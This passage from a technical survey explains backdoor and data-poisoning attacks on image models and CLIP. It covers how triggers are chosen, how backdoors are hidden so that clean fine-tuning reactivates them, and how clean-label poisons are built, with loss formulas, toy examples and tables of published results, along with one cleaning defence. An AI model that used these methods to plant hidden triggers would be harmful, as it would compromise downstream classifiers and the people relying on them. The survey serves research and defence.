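In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tried to design a backdoor for which the inner product is positive. Their attack poisons models like CLIP, which learn from captioned pictures. They choose a trigger that pulls the vectors of triggered pictures into a tight cluster near the centre of the target class. If the attacker also controls the training, two terms added to the loss bring each poisoned picture closer to its caption and keep the model's important weights near their original values.

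Their forgetting bound limits how much one clean step can raise the backdoor loss:

change in L_b ≤ −η (g_b · g_c) + ½ κ η² ‖g_c‖²

The first term is the first-order effect. The second allows for curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient of the backdoor loss changes as the weights move, and κ is an upper limit on that curvature. If the inner product is positive, the backdoor loss can't rise as long as

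η ≤ 2 (g_b · g_c) / (κ ‖g_c‖²)

The bound assumes that the backdoor loss is smooth and that its curvature stays below κ throughout the step. It also assumes that the step uses only clean data and is small enough to stay in a region where poisoned pictures still match their captions closely.

A separate theorem gives conditions under which the inner product isn't negative. In feature space, let m be the distance from the centre of the target class to the average of the other classes, and ε the distance from the centre of the target class to the centre of the triggered cluster. The theorem requires m > cε, where c measures how unevenly the features respond to changes in the weights. If the features respond equally in all directions, c is 1, and the triggered cluster only has to be closer to the target class than the average of the other classes is.

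Let u be the direction from the other classes to the target class, and Δ the remaining gap between the target class and the triggered cluster. The theorem models clean training as a push along u and backdoor training as a push along u + Δ. The inner product of these two directions is at least m(m − ε), which is positive when ε is smaller than m. In the toy classifier, u is (−2, 2, 0). A triggered picture with the vector (0.5, 1.6, 0.3) gives a Δ of (0.5, −0.4, 0.3), so the inner product of u and u + Δ is 6.2.

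Clean training pushes features toward the target class, but clean pictures from other classes also push their own features away from it. The stop sign with glare did this, and it weakened the backdoor even though the triggered vector matched the target's perfectly.

Liang and colleagues also measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It averaged 0.035, which corresponds to an almost perpendicular angle of 88 degrees, and was positive in 75% of batches. After clean fine-tuning, the average was 0.045 and the cosine was positive in 92% of batches. For BadCLIP, an earlier version of the attack, the average was −0.001. These measurements suggest that clean training has little effect on this backdoor and at most tends to strengthen it slightly.

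The bound probably doesn't cover the experiments. Liang and colleagues estimated the largest curvature at 160,000 and fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.0000045. With these values and the average cosine, the bound rules out a rise in the backdoor loss only if the backdoor gradient is at least about ten times as long as the clean one. The bound also covers only a single step of plain gradient descent, whereas they used a variant of Adam, which rescales the steps.

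Stronger, direct evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who fine-tuned all the weights of several poisoned CLIP models on 100,000 clean captioned pictures and then tested the models as zero-shot classifiers on ImageNet.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch, as in BadNets | 97.00% | 64.52% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 98.37% | 32.45% |
| BadEncoder | 88.97% | 53.21% |
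| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 92.50% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% |

Even the plain patch kept most of its effect after the victim retrained every weight, so full retraining does not guarantee safety. But the test conditions favored the attacker, because the clean images came from the same dataset as the poisoned ones, and the victim neither changed the task nor trained a new head.

Training a new head weakened most of these backdoors more. When Liang and colleagues froze the extractor and trained a linear head for ImageNet, the success rate was 87.43% for BadCLIP++ and 0.19% for the plain patch. This fits Carlini and Terzis's results with trained heads.

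### Dormant backdoors in image models

It is easier for a backdoor to survive fine-tuning than to be activated by it. A working backdoor survives if clean training leaves it unchanged. A dormant backdoor starts with a high backdoor loss, which clean training has to reduce. The inner product therefore has to be positive over much of the training and large enough to lower that loss meaningfully.

*Hibernated Backdoor* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2022) described an early attack of this kind. In its scenario, a company buys a face-recognition model, checks it for backdoors and installs it on customers' devices. Each customer then fine-tunes the model on private photographs, which the company can't see, and doesn't have the computing power or expertise to check it again. The trigger does nothing when the company tests the model, but it works after the customer fine-tunes it.

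The attack tries to make the gradients from clean pictures carry information about the backdoor. Ning and colleagues measure this with mutual information, which for two random quantities U and V is

I(U; V) = D_KL(joint distribution of U and V ‖ product of their separate distributions)

D_KL measures how much two distributions differ. U is the gradient from a clean picture, and V is the gradient from the same picture with the trigger and the target label. The mutual information is zero if knowing one gradient reveals nothing about the other. It is hard to calculate for gradients this large, so the attacker trains a second network to tell matching pairs of gradients from mismatched ones, and alters the model to make the pairs easier to tell apart.

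The attacker alternates this with ordinary training and with a "patching" step, which makes the backdoor dormant by training the model to label triggered pictures correctly.

High mutual information doesn't guarantee a positive inner product. If the backdoor gradient were always the exact opposite of the clean one, each would completely determine the other, but every clean step would weaken the backdoor. The evidence that clean training activates the backdoor is therefore experimental.

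In one experiment on handwritten digits, the dormant model assigned 0.16% of triggered pictures to the target class, compared with 0.18% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on 100 clean digits, the dormant model assigned 98.22% of triggered pictures to that class. Its accuracy on clean pictures was about 99.9% before and after fine-tuning. However, the victim's digits came from the same dataset as the attacker's and had the same ten classes. Ning and colleagues tested four datasets and two network architectures in total.

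Shin and Park (*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, 2024) point out that the latent backdoor is less well hidden than this, because pictures with the trigger already produce unusual features inside the released model. Their attack, DeferBad, first plants an ordinary backdoor, then trains the model to ignore the trigger by changing only some of its layers. This is meant to make the concealment more fragile than the backdoor, so that later training disturbs the concealment first.

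The idea for DeferBad came partly from language models, which can lose some of their safety training when fine-tuned on ordinary data. Shin and Park had also noticed that after they trained a model to forget a backdoor, fine-tuning often partly restored it. They tested DeferBad on two sets of small photographs with three older architectures.

### How Poison-then-Hide works

Jin and colleagues studied a harder case for the attacker, in which the victim fine-tunes every weight for a task quite different from the pretraining task. The attacker publishes what looks like an ordinary general-purpose extractor. The attacker can't see or change the victim's data or training, but must anticipate the kind of task and the meaning of the target class well enough to collect a small set of similar labelled pictures. An attacker expecting a pneumonia detector, for example, could use public chest X-rays.

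Jin and colleagues call these pictures surrogate data. In the main experiments, the victim used none of the attacker's pictures, although both sets often came from the same dataset.

The attack has three stages. The first finds a trigger that should work after fine-tuning but not before. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the clean model on the surrogate data, to imitate what the victim might do, and looks for a faint pattern that minimises

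λ₁ × [−ln(1 − p)] + λ₂ × average of [−ln p_k]

Here p is the probability that the original model assigns to the target class on a triggered picture, and p_k is the same probability for the k-th fine-tuned copy. The first term is small when the trigger has little effect on the original model, and the second is small when the trigger makes the fine-tuned copies predict the target class.

This stage resembles the search for a universal adversarial pattern, which works even on models that haven't been tampered with, so the trigger alone might account for some of the attack's success. Fine-tuning the clean extractor and testing the same trigger on the resulting model would measure this, but Jin and colleagues give no figures for that control.

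The second stage trains the backdoor into the extractor. Its loss has four terms:

loss = λ₁ L_clean + λ₂ L_backdoor + λ₃ L_outputs + λ₄ L_weights

The first two train the model on the victim's likely task and the backdoor together. The other two penalise changes from the original model's outputs and weights, so that the published extractor still does well on its original task.

The third stage hides the backdoor. It replaces the backdoor term with a penalty on triggered pictures:

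max(0, m + target-class score − highest other score)

In the toy classifier, a triggered stop sign scores 2 for "speed limit" and 0 for "stop". If m is 1, the penalty is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3, and it falls to zero once "stop" leads by at least 1. This stage only has to keep the target class from winning, so traces of the backdoor may remain in the features.

### Results after full fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues tested the attack on three changes of task. They moved a model pretrained on CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with a digit as the target class. They also moved models pretrained on ImageNet to aerial photographs in 45 classes, with "parking lot" as the target, and to microscope images of lymph-node tissue, with "no tumour" as the target. They compared the attack with the latent backdoor, Hibernated Backdoor, FAB (originally an attack on language models) and NeuBA (which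 doesn't aim for a particular class).

The table shows success rates after full fine-tuning on clean data.

| Extractor and task | Poison-then-Hide | Hibernated Backdoor | FAB | Latent backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 54.10% | 53.81% | 52.33% | Not reported |
| ResNet-50, aerial photographs | 87.05% | 12.30% | 22.40% | 2.26% |
| CLIP, aerial photographs | 60.41% | 2.10% | 2.01% | 1.88% |
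| ResNet-50, tissue | 97.78% | 97.33% | 97.42% | 50.66% |
| CLIP, tissue | 73.30% | 53.10% | 59.88% | 49.39% |

Poison-then-Hide has the highest rate in every row, but two of the five rows are practically ties. Its clear advantage is on the aerial photographs, where the older attacks mostly disappeared. Clean accuracy after fine-tuning was above 91% for every attack in the table, so the victims' classifiers worked well on clean inputs.

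The evidence that the backdoor is dormant before fine-tuning is less convincing. On aerial photographs, the released ResNet-50 model assigned only 0.01% of triggered pictures to the target class. But it classified just 2.09% of ordinary pictures correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among 45 classes, so there was no working classifier for the trigger to mislead. In the Hibernated Backdoor experiment, by contrast, the digit classifier was already 99.86% accurate while its backdoor was dormant.

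### Why the flip rate changes the picture

The tissue task has only two classes, so if about half the pictures show no tumour, a useless trigger will score about 50%, which is all the latent backdoor achieved. Jin and colleagues therefore also report the flip rate in tests where the victim's data differ more from the attacker's. In one, the victim fine-tunes on tissue from three hospitals and tests on tissue from a fourth. In the other, the attacker uses one collection of aerial photographs and the victim uses another, UC Merced. These are the results for ResNet-50.

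| Attack | Tissue, success rate | Tissue, flip rate | Aerial, success rate | Aerial, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 91.94% | 71.81% | 94.11% | 87.46% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 88.34% | 63.26% | 18.99% | 12.33% |
| FAB | 87.75% | 58.34% | 25.31% | 17.93% |
| Latent backdoor | 57.02% | 1.89% | 5.43% | 0.14% |

On tissue, the latent backdoor's trigger did almost nothing, with a flip rate of 1.89%. The success rate of 57.02% overstates how well the backdoor survived, because about 55 percentage points of it come from pictures that show no tumour or that the classifier had already mislabelled "no tumour". The two measures are closer together on aerial photographs because that test has 21 classes, so far fewer pictures belong to the target class.

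Differences between the stronger attacks are also easier to see in the flip rate. On tissue, Poison-then-Hide leads Hibernated Backdoor by 3.6 points in success rate and 8.6 in flip rate. But the 95% confidence intervals for the two flip rates, from five runs each, are ±12 and ±16 points and overlap heavily. Ten paired runs support a small advantage in success rate. The lead on aerial photographs is far too large to be due to chance in a few runs.

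The newest extractor in these tests was DINOv2, the predecessor of the DINOv3 family. Poison-then-Hide had a flip rate on DINOv2 of 40.47% for tissue images and 39.74% for aerial photographs, compared with 23.15% and 5.29% for FAB, the next best attack. A backdoor in a fairly modern extractor can therefore survive full fine-tuning, although even the best attack failed on more than half the pictures.

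### Which parts of the attack matter

Jin and colleagues credit much of the attack's success to teaching the model the victim's task together with the backdoor. During the second stage, the backdoor's success rate passed 90% while clean accuracy on the new task was still near 20%. They saved versions of the model at different levels of accuracy and fine-tuned each one. The versions that had learned the task better tended to keep more of the backdoor, with a correlation of 0.54.

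Their explanation is that the backdoor then uses the same features as the real task, so clean training is less likely to overwrite it. But the correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation, and the more accurate versions had also trained for longer, which might have strengthened the backdoor in other ways. Learning the task also doesn't ensure that the backdoor survives. Hibernated Backdoor reached 68% accuracy on aerial photographs before fine-tuning, but its attack success rate stayed below 20% afterwards.

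Whether the backdoor survived depended heavily on the trigger. When Jin and colleagues replaced their trigger with random noise, a wave pattern or the latent backdoor's trigger, the attack could still reach a high success rate during poisoning, but fine-tuning mostly erased the backdoor.

The simulated victims used to choose the trigger also had to be realistic. Results were unreliable with only one simulated model, and using more than five helped little. On house numbers, five simulated models gave a success rate of about 51%. The rate fell to 26% when the attacker trained these models only briefly, and to 38% when the attacker used a tenth of the data.

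Hiding the backdoor contributed little to its survival. The success rate after fine-tuning was 59% in the standard version and 52% without the penalty in the third stage. Changing the strength of the penalty raised or lowered the rate by only a few points.

A large amount of clean data didn't remove the backdoor. The attack still succeeded 55.29% of the time when the victim had about 200 times as many pictures of house numbers as the attacker. This is consistent with the gradient explanation, in which the effect of the clean pictures depends on their content as well as their number.

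Nobody has yet explained why clean training reactivates the backdoor. Jin and colleagues prove that the victim's model will respond to the trigger if it stays close enough to one of the attacker's simulated models, but the allowance for differences between the two grows with

(1 + ηL)^T

where T is the number of training steps and L limits how fast the gradient can change. If ηL is 0.01, this factor reaches about 21,000 after 1,000 steps, so the guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful. They say themselves that their theory doesn't establish how reactivation happens, and that the experiments are the main evidence for it.

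### When Poison-then-Hide fails

The attacker has to guess the task quite accurately. Jin and colleagues tested this with the photographed house numbers of SVHN and the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have the same classes but look very different. The attacker prepared the backdoor with house numbers and chose "2" as the target.

| Victim fine-tunes on | Test pictures | Clean accuracy | Success rate | Flip rate |
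|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | House numbers | 97.37% | 54.10% | 45.22% |
| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 89.18% | 11.55% | 1.07% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 99.39% | 10.37% | 0.04% |

In the last row, the trigger has no real effect, because the 10.37% success rate is just the share of digits that the classifier calls "2" anyway. The middle row shows that changing only the test pictures is enough to disable the trigger, even when the victim's model still contains a working backdoor. In the first row, the victim's house numbers included those used to plant the backdoor, so Jin and colleagues use that row only to confirm that the backdoor works on house numbers.

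An attacker who correctly guesses that the victim will classify digits can therefore still fail completely. The results on aerial photographs show that the attack can tolerate some difference between the two datasets, but there is no general rule for how much. Ordinary noise can also disrupt the attack. On the second set of aerial photographs, moderate noise lowered the attack's success rate from 94% to 36% and clean accuracy from 90% to 74%.

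The backdoor also fails if the victim has clean, correctly labelled copies of all the pictures that the attacker poisoned. Jin and colleagues found that the success rate was 99.65% when the victim had none of these copies and 0% when the victim had all of them. With a quarter or half of them, it averaged just under 50%, but the confidence interval was so wide that the backdoor must have survived in some runs and almost vanished in others. A victim can't collect these copies deliberately without knowing which pictures the attacker used, but could have them by accident if both relied on the same public dataset.

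Training an adapter instead of the whole model didn't remove the backdoor in the one case tested. Jin and colleagues used LoRA to adapt a poisoned ResNet-18 to house numbers, training 2.54% of the weights. The attack's success rate was 54.98%, almost the same as with full fine-tuning, and clean accuracy was 96.21%. This was a single run with one LoRA configuration on a small, old network, and they reported no flip rate.

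## What if the model is sound and only the fine-tuning data is poisoned?

An attacker who can only add pictures to the victim's fine-tuning data can still cause errors in a classifier built on an extractor that no one has tampered with. They can make it misclassify one chosen picture, plant a backdoor or lower its overall accuracy. They may not need access to the victim's systems, because they can post the pictures online and wait for the victim to collect them.

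The simplest method is to supply wrong labels. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, calculated how few labels an attacker would have to change before a linear classifier could fit the training data and still misclassify a chosen test example. For one handwritten 0, changing two labels among thousands was enough to make "4" a possible answer. But a person who checks the data can spot a 0 labelled "4", so researchers have concentrated on clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned picture has the label a careful person would give it.

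### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how a correctly labelled picture can mislead a head. The attacker picks a picture c that they want the finished classifier to get wrong, and an ordinary picture s from the target class. They then look for a new picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(c)‖² + β ‖x − s‖²

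The first term is small when the extractor gives x nearly the same feature vector as c. The second is small when x looks like s, so that a person will give it the target class's label. A large β makes the poison look more like s but makes it harder to match c's features.

Unlike BadEncoder, this attack changes a picture and leaves the extractor as published. The attacker also doesn't have to alter c, which matters if they can't control what the camera records.

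In the running example, suppose the extractor maps a particular dented stop sign to (2, 0, 5). The attacker alters a picture of a speed-limit sign until the extractor maps it to the same vector, and the victim adds the picture to the training data with its correct label, "speed limit". The table compares the original head with a second head that also fits the poison. The second head's rows are (1, 0, −0.3) for stop and (0, 1, 0.3) for speed limit.

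| Picture | Feature vector | "Speed limit" probability, original head | "Speed limit" probability, poisoned head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | (2, 0, 0) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary speed-limit sign | (0, 2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Poison, which looks like a speed-limit sign | (2, 0, 5) | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Dented stop sign, not in the training data | (2, 0, 5) | 0.12 | 0.73 |

Training can freely change the third weight in each row because no ordinary picture uses the third feature. The difference between the two rows changes from (−1, 1, 0) to (−1, 1, 0.6). The class boundary is perpendicular to this difference, so it turns by 23 degrees, which puts the dented stop sign on the wrong side. I chose these weights to match the average turn that Shafahi and colleagues measured in a real network.

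The attack depends on the dent. If the chosen sign had the vector (2, 0, 0), the poison's label would conflict with the label on every ordinary stop sign in the dataset, and the head would learn the majority label.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a frozen extractor with a new head for telling dogs from fish. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different chosen picture and a single poison among about 1,800 training pictures. Every trial succeeded, and accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. They point out that this task favoured the attacker because the head, with 2,048 weights and only 1,801 pictures to fit, could fit every label, including the poison's.

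### Why full training takes more poisons

When every weight can change, training can fit the poison by correcting how the extractor represents the altered picture instead of turning the boundary. In the toy example, the poison's vector would move back to (0, 2, 0), and the dented stop sign would stay at (2, 0, 5), on the correct side.

When Shafahi and colleagues tried a single poison on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, it failed, and the boundary turned by no more than a fraction of a degree. To stop training from separating the poisons from the chosen picture, they made about 50 poisons from different starting pictures and blended a faint copy of the chosen picture into each. Training then tended to pull the chosen picture into the target class along with the poisons.

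This made the classifier label a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. When the aim was to get a plane labeled as a frog, the attack succeeded for 53% of randomly chosen planes and 70% of the planes that the original classifier labeled with the lowest confidence.

### How Bullseye Polytope surrounds a picture

A poison that matches the chosen picture in one extractor may not match it in another. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, therefore place several poisons around the chosen picture in feature space, so that their average matches it. If there are k poisons x₁ to x_k, the attacker minimises

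‖f(c) − (f(x₁) + … + f(x_k)) / k‖² / ‖f(c)‖²

averaged over several substitute extractors, with a limit on how much each picture may change. Dividing by ‖f(c)‖² stops an extractor with unusually large features from dominating the average.

The method works because the head is linear. If f(c) is the average of the poisons' vectors, the target class's lead over any other class on c is the average of its leads on the poisons. Suppose two poisons have the vectors (2, 1, 4) and (2, −1, 6), whose average is the dented stop sign's vector, (2, 0, 5). The poisoned head above gives "speed limit" a lead of 1.4 on one poison and 0.6 on the other, so its lead on the dented sign is 1.0. Training the head to label the poisons correctly therefore makes it mislabel the chosen picture.

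An earlier attack, Convex Polytope, allows the chosen picture to be anywhere inside the region that the poisons enclose. Its search can stop once the picture is just inside the edge, where a slightly different extractor can put it outside again. Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether the central position helps by giving the poisons fixed but unequal weights. The attack generally worked better when the weights were closer to equal.

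### Why knowing the extractor matters

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, built a common benchmark because researchers had tested these attacks under very different conditions. The victim trains a ten-class head on a frozen extractor, using 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker has access to one extractor. The table gives the success rates Aghakhani and colleagues report for this benchmark, including results from some extra tests of their own.

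| Attack | Victim uses the attacker's extractor | Same architecture, different weights | Other architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 6% | 4% to 7% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 4% to 8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 10% | 6% to 9% |

Even with the right architecture, the wrong weights ruin the attack. Some of the remaining successes may just be ordinary errors.

An attacker can partly make up for not having the victim's extractor. Aghakhani and colleagues used 18 substitute extractors, trained on the same data as the victim's, and allowed larger changes to the pictures. With five poisons among 500 pictures, the attack succeeded about 41% of the time across all pairs of classes. When the substitutes and the victim's extractor shared no training pictures, the rate was 20% to 25%.

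These results show that freezing a popular public extractor is risky, because the attacker can download the same file. Getting the weights from a trusted source protects against tampering but doesn't keep them secret. Fine-tuning every weight makes the features harder for the attacker to predict, but it isn't a complete defence. In one test, the victim fully fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model on data that included photographs of cars, and Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 51% of the time.

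An attack that targets one exact picture is of limited use if the camera will photograph the object from a new angle, so Aghakhani and colleagues averaged the features of five photographs of the same car. With a frozen feature extractor, the attack then worked on about half of the photographs taken from other angles, without extra poisons.

### Some pictures are much harder to attack

Average success rates can hide large differences between chosen pictures. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, mainly with gradient matching, an attack on networks trained from scratch. Gradient matching alters the poisons so that their training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for the chosen picture with the wrong label.

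In 900 attacks on pictures of planes, the average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. To predict which pictures are vulnerable, Xu and colleagues trained clean models from many random starting points and recorded how often the models classified each picture correctly during training. The attacks succeeded 47% of the time on planes that the models almost always got right and 94% of the time on those they most often got wrong.

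The same pattern appeared for feature collision and Bullseye Polytope with a frozen extractor. A likely reason, which Aghakhani and colleagues offer, is that their attack mostly fails when the training data contain correctly labelled pictures very close to the picture the attacker chose. A victim can use this measure to decide which pictures need protection without knowing anything about the attack. However, it didn't predict vulnerability consistently on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training pictures per class.

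### Poisons without a visible trigger

In the *BadNets* attack, the poisoned pictures contain the trigger and have the wrong label, so a careful reviewer could notice both. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) avoids this with feature collision. The attacker pastes the trigger onto a picture from the class they want misclassified, then alters a picture from the target class until its features match those of the triggered picture. Only the altered picture enters the training data. It looks normal and has the correct label, and the trigger stays hidden until the attacker uses it.

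Suppose that, in the toy example, a sticker rather than a dent moves stop signs to (2, 0, 5). The same poison then makes the head misclassify every stop sign with the sticker, even though no training picture contains the sticker. As with a tampered head, this works only if the untampered extractor already responds to the sticker.

A real extractor gives different triggered pictures different vectors, so Saha and colleagues matched many poisons to many triggered pictures, with the trigger in random positions. They then trained heads on a frozen extractor to separate pairs of ImageNet classes, adding 100 poisons to the 800 clean pictures of the target class. Accuracy on triggered pictures fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The visible, mislabelled poisons of *BadNets* were only slightly more effective, lowering accuracy on triggered pictures to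 42.4%.

The attack is weaker in harder settings. With 20 classes, the trigger worked on 69% of pictures when the attacker aimed at one class, but on 31% when they aimed at all the others. In a two-class test, accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 50% to 65% when the victim retrained the last three layers instead of only the last one. In the common benchmark, where poisons made up 1% of the data, the attack succeeded 10% of the time even with the right extractor.

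*Sleeper Agent* (2021) extended hidden triggers to networks trained from scratch. While making the poisons, the attacker periodically retrains a substitute model on them so that they suit the model as it changes. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) applies feature collision to speech recordings instead of images.

### Lowering accuracy on everything

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who wants the classifier to do badly on all pictures. The victim freezes a trusted extractor and trains only a linear head. The attacker knows the extractor, the clean training data and the training method, and can add correctly labelled pictures.

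Their main attack is called gradient canceling. The attacker chooses a bad set of head weights ω and looks for poisons such that

gradient of the clean loss at ω + gradient of the poison loss at ω = 0

Training a linear head stops making progress where the total gradient is zero, and these poisons hold the head at the bad weights by making the gradient zero there. In the toy classifier, suppose the attacker wants every weight to be zero, which makes the head guess. For each ordinary pair of signs, they could add a picture labelled "speed limit" with the vector (2, 0, 0) and one labelled "stop" with the vector (0, 2, 0). Each vector then appears equally often with both labels, so the head can do no better than guess. With one pair of poisons for every ten clean pairs, the poisons would need vectors ten times as long, such as (20, 0, 0) and (0, 20, 0).

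An input-space attack searches for the poisoned pictures directly. Without limits, it produces pictures that look like noise, with pixel values far outside the normal range. Limits that keep the pictures realistic make the search much harder.

The feature-targeted attack has three stages. The attacker chooses bad weights for the head, finds feature vectors that would keep the head at those weights, and then looks for realistic pictures that produce those vectors. The best method for the last stage, feature matching, uses nearly the same objective as *Poison Frogs*.

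Lu and colleagues tested two settings, both with CIFAR-10 as the victim's task. The extractor was pretrained either on the same CIFAR-10 pictures without labels, which they call "fine-tuning", or on ImageNet, which they call "transfer learning". Despite the names, the victim trains only the head in both settings. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the victim lost when the attacker added 1,500 poisons to 50,000 clean pictures.

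| Attack | Extractor trained on CIFAR-10 | Extractor trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Input-space, no limits on the pictures | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Input-space, realistic pictures | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Feature vectors inserted directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Feature-targeted, with feature matching | 6.30 | 21.53 |

Accuracy without poisons was 89.71% with the CIFAR-10 extractor and 93.03% with the ImageNet one. Inserting feature vectors directly isn't a realistic attack, but it shows how much weaker the attack becomes when the attacker has to turn the vectors back into pictures.

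About 12% of the poisons that caused the 21.53-point loss had abnormally large pixel values, and removing them reduced the loss to 7.21 points. With similar filtering, the loss was 6.33 points on a vision transformer and 7.05 on CLIP. The loss was 15.33 points on images of lymph-node tissue, which are very different from ImageNet photographs.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a victim is more vulnerable when the new task differs from the pretraining data. The tissue result supports this, but the comparison in the table is less clear because the two extractors also have different architectures.

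Freezing the extractor makes feature collision on a single picture easier, but it can also protect the victim. Lu and colleagues tested an attack that slightly alters every training picture, so that a network learns the alterations instead of the objects. The attack lowered accuracy by 29.04 points when the victim fine-tuned every weight of the ImageNet extractor, but by only 7.88 when the victim froze the extractor and trained just the head.

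### Cleaning the data

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) retested three clean-label attacks and several ways of removing the poisons. In CIFAR-10 tests with 500 poisons among 50,000 images, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials, gradient matching in 75% to 100% and feature collision in 15% to 35%. The attacker knew the extractor in the Bullseye Polytope and feature collision tests. These older attacks still work, at least against ResNet-18s, which are much older than DINOv3.

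SAGE, their cleaning method, starts from a few pictures that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. The standard set has 22 pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons. A separate extractor, trained on different data, measures how similar each remaining picture is to these 22. If sim_j is the cosine similarity to confirmed picture j, and g_j is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean picture, the poison score is

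Σ exp(τ sim_j) g_j / Σ exp(τ sim_j)

The number τ controls how much the closest matches count. If τ is 13, a picture with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean pictures scores 0.83. SAGE removes every picture that scores at least 0.5. It doesn't train a classifier on the 22 pictures, which would be far too few.

The table shows average results for gradient matching at a medium strength. Deep k-NN removes a picture if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. EPIC removes pictures whose gradients are isolated from those of the other pictures.

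| Cleaning method | Pictures removed | Poisons among them | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE found by far the most poisons, but the success rates in this test are hard to interpret. Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poisons in place, yet the attack nearly stopped working and accuracy fell by almost five points. Both changes probably came partly from something besides the removed pictures, perhaps a difference in how the researchers retrained the models.

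The evidence that SAGE works against Bullseye Polytope is clearer. SAGE removed nearly all the poisons, lowered the attack's success rate to 0% and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point or less. On Tiny ImageNet it found only half the poisons, and the success rate fell from 30% to 10%, a difference of four attacks in 20 trials. SAGE also left some backdoors partly working. One trigger, blended across the whole picture, still succeeded 46% of the time after cleaning, down from 94%.

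The main practical difficulty is finding the first two poisons. If 1% of the pictures are poisoned, an expert has to inspect about 200 on average to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of clean-label poisons. At that rate, the expert would need to inspect about 1,400 pictures and might also confirm some poisons as clean. Han and colleagues didn't test the method with such mistakes in the confirmed set. They also didn't test it against an attacker who deliberately makes the poisons unlike one another, which they identify as a threat to the method's central assumption.

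## What must an input contain to cause the error?

An input triggers the planted error when it moves the feature vector far enough that the target class scores highest. Depending on the attack, the input may need a sticker, a faint pattern, a certain pair of sunglasses or nothing unusual. Some patterns also fool classifiers that nobody has tampered with.

### From pixels to class scores

When a car's camera photographs the stop sign with the sticker, software crops and resizes the photograph, and the sticker becomes a small group of pixel values. The extractor turns all the pixels into a feature vector, the head turns the vector into a score for each class, and the car acts on the class with the highest score. A text classifier works the same way but starts from pieces of words instead of pixels.

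The attacks in the earlier sections act at different steps of this path. The table shows how the sticker affects each version of the toy classifier. In the last row, as in the data-poisoning example, the sticker raises the third feature to 5 instead of 1.

| What the attacker changed | Feature vector | Stop score | Speed-limit score | Where the error arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | No error |
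| Head | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 5 | In the scores, through the planted weight |
| Extractor | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 | In the feature vector |
| Fine-tuning data | (2, 0, 5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | In the scores, through weights the victim's own training produced |

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, measured the last two steps in a real network, a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with 10% of its training pictures poisoned. They averaged the feature vectors of clean pictures (μ_clean) and of the same pictures with the trigger (μ_trig). The backdoor direction is then

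d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

Multiplying the head's weights by d gives a large positive value for the target class and small values for the others, so a shift along d raises the target's score and barely changes the other scores.

To check this, Abad and colleagues took the feature vectors of 100 clean pictures and moved them along d without changing the pictures. The average probability of the target class was about 7% with no shift, 90% at 0.6 of the trigger's full shift and nearly 100% at the full shift. The toy classifier with the tampered head behaves similarly, with probabilities of 12%, 73% and 95% at the same three points. The attacker therefore doesn't have to reproduce the trigger perfectly. But between 0.3 and 0.7 of the full shift, the results varied widely, so a weakened trigger works on some pictures and fails on others.

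### Six kinds of condition

Few papers measure how often ordinary inputs set off a backdoor by accident, so the last column of this table is based mostly on how each kind of trigger works.

| What the input must contain | Who alters it | Does it work through a camera? | Accidental activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed patch | The attacker, on the object or in the file | Yes, if the patch is visible and well placed | Rare, unless similar objects are common |
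| A faint pattern over the whole picture | The attacker, in the file | Usually not | Very unlikely |
| An optimised trigger | The attacker, in the file or in print | Sometimes, if it is a printed patch | Very unlikely |
| A natural property, such as sunglasses or a person's identity | Nobody, or the person wearing the object | Yes | Whenever an ordinary input has the property |
| One particular picture | Nobody | Only if a new photograph is similar enough | Close copies only |
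| Nothing | Nobody | Yes | Every input of the affected kind |

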